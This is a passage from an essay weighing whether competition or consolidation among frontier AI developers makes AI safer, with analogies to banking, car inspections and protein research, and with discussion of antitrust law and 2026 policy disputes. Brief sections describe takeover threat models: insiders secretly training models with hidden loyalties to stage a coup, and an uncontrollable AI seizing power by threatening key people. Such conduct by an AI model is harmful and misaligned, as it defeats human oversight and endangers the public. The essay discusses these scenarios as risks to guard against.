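AI customers are like the patients when they worry about wrong answers or leaked data, and like the drivers when the main danger is to other people. For risks that buyers can't see, the 1990s hospital market is the closer comparison. AI prices aren't fixed either, and a buyer can compare two models' prices and benchmark scores in minutes but can't easily tell which developer took more care.

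### Banks with less to lose

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks riskier. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that it does, because it reduces a bank's charter value. Charter value is what the right to stay in business is worth to the bank's owners, mainly through future profits. American banks then paid the same rate for deposit insurance however risky they were. Owners kept the gains if a gamble succeeded, and the insurer covered much of the loss if it failed badly. A valuable charter gave owners a reason not to gamble, because they would lose it if the bank failed.

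Keeley tested this on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that falling charter values were associated with greater risk. This evidence is weaker than the Chilean study's because inflation, interest rates and much else also changed for American banks in those years.

In 2005, the economists John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied that Keeley's side had ignored borrowers. Banks with more competitors charge less interest. A business that pays less interest keeps more of its profit, so it has less reason to take risks and is less likely to default. Competition could therefore make banks safer.

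Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that lower interest rates also reduce a bank's income from repaid loans, and that this income helps cover losses on the loans that fail. Suppose a bank makes 100 equal loans, loses half the value of each one that fails, and has no other costs or reserves. At 10% interest it can survive 16 failures, but at 5% only nine.

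When their model includes both effects, banks' risk generally follows a U-shaped curve as the number of competitors grows. The first few competitors reduce risk because borrowers become less likely to default, but beyond some point more competitors increase it because banks' income no longer covers the losses. Later empirical studies have supported all three positions, so the direction of the effect remains unsettled.

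Keeley's argument fits AI better than the reply does. A catastrophe could cost far more than a developer is worth, so the public would bear most of the loss, much as the deposit insurer did. The reply depends on lower prices making borrowers behave more safely, and there is no obvious reason why cheaper AI would make its users do the same.

A high valuation doesn't necessarily discourage an AI company from taking risks the way a valuable charter discourages a bank. A bank could keep its charter value by staying solvent, but much of a frontier developer's valuation may depend on continuing to release better models. If so, falling behind could destroy that value almost as surely as an accident, which would give the company more reason to hurry.

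### Which measure predicted care

The table compares the measures in these industries. For hospitals, it describes the market after the 2006 reform.

| Industry | Measure linked to care | What customers could see | Who bore most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Expected chance of having a rival | Published quality scores | Scientists who relied on or repeated the work |
| Car inspections | Number of local rivals, especially the first | Whether the car passed | People breathing the air |
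| Hospitals | Scope for local competition, which improved care | Published information on quality | Patients |
| Banks | Future profits lost in a failure | Little, and insured depositors had no need to look | The deposit insurer |

Only the protein study allows a direct comparison between actual rivals and the threat of them. Hill and Stein found that structures took about five months less when a second team really was working on the same protein, but were hardly any worse. They argue that teams usually can't see their rivals, so they respond to the chance of having one. To estimate the effect of that chance, they compared human proteins with those of other species, because the medical uses of human proteins attract more teams. By this method, an increase of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of a race lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. But this assumes that human proteins differ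 in quality only because of competition. If they also differ for some other reason, racing may save time with little loss of quality, as the simpler comparison suggests.

The timing in Chile also suggests that expectations matter. Firms knew about a new competitor roughly a year in advance, and existing stations became more lenient about six months before it opened. The number of active rivals had not yet changed, so a researcher who used only that number would have concluded that competition played no part.

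The number of rivals predicted behaviour best when it rose from zero to one. Frontier AI passed that point some time ago. If frontier AI resembles Chile's inspection markets, care would have fallen most when GPT-4 first faced a close rival, and later entrants would have made less difference. OpenAI reportedly cut testing from months to days, which fits that pattern but has other possible explanations.

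None of these industries provides a good test of market share as a measure of competition. A New York garage that tested only its own fleet could have a small share of the state's inspections and still face no competition from nearby garages. How easily a garage's customers could leave was a better measure of the competition it faced.

Researchers could measure expected competition in AI by copying Hill and Stein's survey. Before each launch, they could ask a developer's staff how likely a rival is to release a better model within a month, and later compare the answers with the tests the developer completed.

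## Would fewer developers be safer?

Car inspectors in Chile became more lenient mainly when a monopoly gained its first rival. If AI developers behave the same way, going from five developers to four would change little, and only a return to a single developer would remove most of the pressure to hurry. But that is also the outcome opponents of consolidation fear most.

Davidson and Hadshar examine that extreme case in an essay about a single Western project to build AGI. The existing projects would merge, or all but the leader would shut down, with heavy involvement from the US government. Only one project would then do pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. They conclude that it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

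### Fewer gambles and fewer targets

A developer with no rivals can test a model for another month without worrying that someone else will release first. It may also have more to lose from a disaster. Vipra and Korinek suggest that developers in a concentrated market could account more fully for accidents and misuse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that another month of testing would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and that a disaster would wipe out an AI industry worth $2 trillion. The month is then worth $2 billion to the industry. If the industry consists of five equal companies, each counts only its own $400 million share and skips the tests if they cost more than that. If all five merged, the new company would count the full $2 billion.

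A reader who commented on Davidson and Hadshar's essay makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on racing. Each attempt to build AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are disasters. If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of building an AI that nobody can control, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

With one project, the chance of a hostile AI is 10%. The commenter thinks a single hostile AI could be enough to take control, because attacking people is easier than protecting them. It might only need to threaten a few of the right people, and a safe AI built three months earlier would not be much protection.

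Fewer developers would also be easier to monitor. Dario Amodei's plan for slowing down would put a team of outside evaluators inside every frontier developer. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). People qualified for this work are scarce. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes the writer SE Gyges as saying that METR, the group Amodei named as an example, doesn't have enough staff. The same evaluators could watch two companies more closely than five.

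Thieves would have fewer targets too. The best models are so similar that a thief can pick the company with the weakest security and still get a model close to the frontier. A single project could spend more on security than any of today's companies, and would probably have government help.

Davidson and Hadshar are less sure that a single project would be better protected from theft. It would be a more valuable target, so attacks on it might be more serious and start sooner. Some weaknesses also grow with the size of an organisation, since every extra employee or building is another way in. And the government could require strong security from several companies without merging them.

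### Fewer outsiders to check the developer

Davidson and Hadshar argue that a single project would concentrate power in several ways. Fewer outsiders would have the skills and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have worse AI than it did. It would also probably work closely with the government, which would remove another independent check.

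The worst outcome they consider is a coup, in which a small group secretly trains the project's models to favour its own interests and then uses them to seize permanent control of the country. Rival developers would make this harder, because they would have similar technology and might detect the hidden loyalties. But competition could also make a coup easier, because a chief executive in a close race has an excuse to skip the checks that would uncover the plot.

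Supporters of consolidation can answer that even with a single project, many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and that the law could bar the project from political lobbying or buying media companies. Davidson and Hadshar discuss these safeguards but doubt that they would last. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, whereas a project with no rivals would follow such rules only as long as somebody could enforce them.

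A merged developer would still ignore most of the harm to other people. Suppose the disaster in the earlier example would cost the public $20 trillion on top of the industry's $2 trillion. The extra month of testing would then be worth $22 billion to everyone combined, but the merged company would count only $2 billion of that, or 9%. That is five times what each separate company would count, but the merged company would still skip the tests if they cost it $3 billion.

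Vipra and Korinek also cite the usual harms of monopoly, such as higher prices and restricted supply, and the danger that a dominant company will gain influence over its regulators. They warn about much of the economy depending on the same model. A fault in it could appear in banks, hospitals and government offices at the same time, and customers would have no independent model to check its answers against.

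### One bad project or one good one

Davidson replied to the urn argument by suggesting that one good project might save everyone. A careful lab could find a way to make AI safe and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that the other labs changed course. It could also show that safe development is commercially viable, which would remove the other labs' excuse for not doing it.

Suppose each project has a 40% chance of learning how to build safe AI, and the projects' chances are independent. The table shows how much depends on which side is right.

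| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | 40% | 92% |
| All succeed | 40% | 1% |

Five projects are far better than one if one success is enough to protect everybody, but far worse if one failure is enough to ruin everything. In practice the projects would not be independent, because developers use similar methods and hire from one another. If they all succeed or fail together, the number of projects makes no difference.

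Davidson thinks that one good project outweighs one bad one and will for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. The commenter doubted that companies would give away valuable methods, and had not seen them compete to be the most careful, in a "race to the top".

In September 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. This is a small example of one developer copying another's safety commitment, which couldn't happen if there were only one developer. So far these are only promises, and Karpf expects little from them. He argues that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators who earn as much will depend on the same funders.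 He points out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it.

The urn argument also depends on the number of attempts, not the number of companies. One company that trains a new frontier model every two months takes as many risks in a year as six companies that each train one. A merger reduces the number of risks only if the merged company trains fewer models than the separate companies would have.

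### Merging at home, racing abroad

A merger of all the American developers would end the race between them, but the merged company would still have Chinese rivals. Davidson and Hadshar argue that the pressure from China depends mainly on the size of America's lead. A country that is far ahead can slow down without falling behind, so moving faster now could let it be more cautious later.

Pooling computing power might create such a lead. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest American developers together used about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a project merging all five would move about 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI. In a year it would make as much progress as OpenAI alone would in 22 months. If Chinese developers had only matched OpenAI's pace during that year,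 the merged project could then pause for several months without losing its original lead.

But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the US. The American project might also move more slowly than its computing power would lead us to expect, because it would be more bureaucratic and have fewer competing ideas. China could also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan and cutting off TSMC's chips.

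The government might not use a longer lead to slow down. If it had merged the country's AI companies to beat China, it would find a pause hard to justify. The pressure to win exists even without a merger. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that President Trump answered the September calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Models would be harder to steal from a single project, but China would try harder to steal them, and one successful theft could wipe out America's lead. Davidson and Hadshar note that if China could steal models easily, America would have less reason to race, since it couldn't stay ahead. They don't recommend making theft easy, because criminals and terrorists could steal the models too.

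Their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China. They accept that they could be wrong, particularly if China lacks the chips to respond. Chinese companies officially own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, which supports that possibility, but have still stayed within months of the American frontier.

Amodei prefers to negotiate with China directly. He thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. He argues that either side would lose little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." Such a limit would not require American companies to merge, but each country would need a way to check that the other was complying.

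### A merger that adds a rival at the front

Mergers that leave more than one developer can have quite different effects, depending on which companies merge. The table applies two imaginary mergers to Epoch AI's estimates of chip use for December 2025. It assumes that every developer uses the same share of its computing power for research, and again uses Gan's square-root rule.

| | HHI for chip use | Largest developer | Pace of the second largest, compared with the largest |
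|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 2,220 | OpenAI | 95% |
| Meta and SpaceXAI merge | 2,550 | OpenAI | 96% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic merge | 3,320 | The merged company | 73% |

A merger between Meta and SpaceXAI would raise measured concentration without reducing the pressure on OpenAI. The HHI would rise by about 330 points, more than three times the increase at which American regulators presume that a merger is harmful, and the number of developers would fall from five to four. But OpenAI would have two rivals moving at more than 90% of its pace instead of one. Without the merger, Meta would move at 76% of OpenAI's pace and SpaceXAI at 59%.

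A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would do more to reduce pressure on the leader, because it would leave Google DeepMind well behind. The effect on safety would depend on how DeepMind responded. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable follower that is desperate to avoid losing takes the greatest risks. Google has other profitable businesses, so DeepMind may be less desperate to win than a company that only makes AI.

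Two leading labs have already merged. In 2023, Google combined its AI lab, Google Brain, with DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. An HHI based on companies would not have changed, because Google owned both, but the number of leading labs fell by one. Later that year, Vipra and Korinek judged that the merged lab's best model came close to GPT-4. In December 2025, the lab's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI to declare a code red. Google might have caught up without the merger, but having one fewer lab did not end the pressure on OpenAI.

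### A dominant chip supplier

A monopoly in chips doesn't remove any developer from the race. TSMC already makes most AI chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites a description of ASML's position as a "near-total monopoly". AI developers have raced despite this concentration. A chip supplier earns more when its customers try to outbuild one another, so it has little reason to discourage them.

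A chip monopoly probably helps safety mainly by making rules easier to enforce. A government that wanted to limit the size of training runs could start by requiring one supplier to record where its chips go. This would be harder with 20 suppliers in ten countries. But with only one supplier, a war or an earthquake could cut off chips for everyone, including safety researchers.

### A dominant chatbot

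If a company's customers will stay whatever its rivals do, it can delay a release without losing them. But if rivals think they can replace it, its dominance gives them more to gain by trying.

Suppose chatbots earn $100 billion a year. If four companies expect to split that equally no matter which has the best model, coming first earns nothing extra. If they expect the winner to get $70 billion and the others $10 billion each, coming first earns an extra $60 billion a year. The second market is more concentrated, with an HHI of 5,200 compared with 2,500 in the first, and its companies have a much stronger reason to race.

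Vipra and Korinek warn about this kind of contest. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products, could become useful in almost every industry, so the winner might gain power over much of the economy. Developers competing for that position could rush out unsafe models. A market could therefore be most dangerous while it is becoming a monopoly.

That makes it hard to use consolidation as a safety policy. A merger might end the contest, but until then companies compete harder because they expect only one of them to end up with the market. More than one company may also be able to survive. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit.

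Vipra and Korinek want regulators to keep the market open to newcomers and to stop leading developers from using their models to dominate other industries. They would also regulate the leaders somewhat like electricity companies, with standards for safety, price and access. Newcomers could increase the pressure to hurry, so this plan depends on safety standards strong enough to withstand that pressure.

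Davidson and Hadshar's proposal involves a similar trade-off. To prevent one lab from gaining overwhelming power, they suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell rivals the weights (trained parameters) of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. This would limit how far ahead any lab could get, but it would also leave a careful leader less time to work on safety.

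### What competitors may agree to

Developers could gain some of the safety benefits of a merger by cooperating as separate companies. Felstead's examples include testing each other's models, reporting accidents, sharing safety methods, pooling computing power for tests and agreeing to pause when a model becomes too dangerous.

American law allows some of this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

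Joint safety research would usually fall under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this for qualifying projects, and Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify. The Act also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, whereas the winner of an ordinary antitrust case can collect three times that amount. For a $100 million loss, the defendants would pay $100 million instead of $300 million.

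A joint pause is legally much riskier. Companies that agree to stop developing a product are restricting output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act is meant to prevent, and the research law explicitly excludes such agreements. But Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful form of cooperation. Gan's results support this, because in the model a common rule does much more good when it limits speed as well as requiring safety research. So the law is least helpful for the kind of cooperation most likely to slow a race.

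OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival gets close to AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to help, so the promise could turn into an agreement between the two companies. The result would be close to a merger, and Felstead thinks it might break the law. But the charter doesn't define a safety-conscious rival, so OpenAI may never have to act on the promise.

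### The request for a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or new laws to get started.

*FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that three days after the request, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together. He said they wanted barriers against new competitors. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

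By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they wanted as broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had originally asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", which suggests that it saw the exemption as a way to keep competitors out. The government has shown no sign since then that it will grant one.

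Critics of the slowdown disagree about what should replace it. The technology investor David Sacks, writing before Amodei's September essay, objected to creating any AI regulator. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that a "DMV for AI" would leave models queued for approval and give China an advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's safety proposals to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. If these critics are right, strict rules could reduce the number of developers even without mergers.

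Amodei has rejected what he called a "false choice" between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He pointed out that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. That is a fair reply to the claim that all regulation helps large companies, but it doesn't show that these particular rules would spare small ones.

Karpf wants more government control. He believes Amodei's worry is sincere, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he sees as the company winning the race. He would rather have the FTC enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they still want some form of safety talks.

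### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They claim the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

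The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* relies on news reports and the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It cites no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance. It also uses his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

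A request for permission is weak evidence that the companies had already made a deal. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and his statement may matter more. If that work covered only testing methods, it would be easier to defend than an agreement on speed.

The subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything, because leading models kept coming out at about the usual pace that autumn. But they also want the court to forbid the alleged agreement.

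The plaintiffs object to private agreements between rivals. They do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or even an exemption. They asked for triple damages and a jury trial, and no ruling on their claims appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Guidance instead of an exemption

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) quotes them anonymously and doesn't say how many answered, so it isn't a survey of the profession.

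One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another worried about asking courts to weigh safety against competition at all, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to dangerous work, and the court rejected that defence. AI developers who said that competition was making them careless would be making a similar argument.

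The expert who cited that case preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. The Department of Justice can tell companies in a business review letter whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. Another expert asked for prompt replies, which would matter a great deal in AI because a letter that takes several months would not help companies that want to pause next week.

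Guidance may also have a better chance politically. In December 2024, the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against withdrawing them, so he could be open to new guidelines even though he distrusts requests for an exemption.

Companies may not need to wait for either. According to Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is more reassuring for shared tests and accident reports than for a joint pause.

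A speed limit set by Congress would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law, not making a deal with one another. It would also slow every American developer without merging any of them. One of the Chamber's experts favoured regulation for a similar reason, arguing that developers had already shown they would not put safety first. But Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, and the accord that companies signed at the White House two weeks later let each of them go as fast as it liked.
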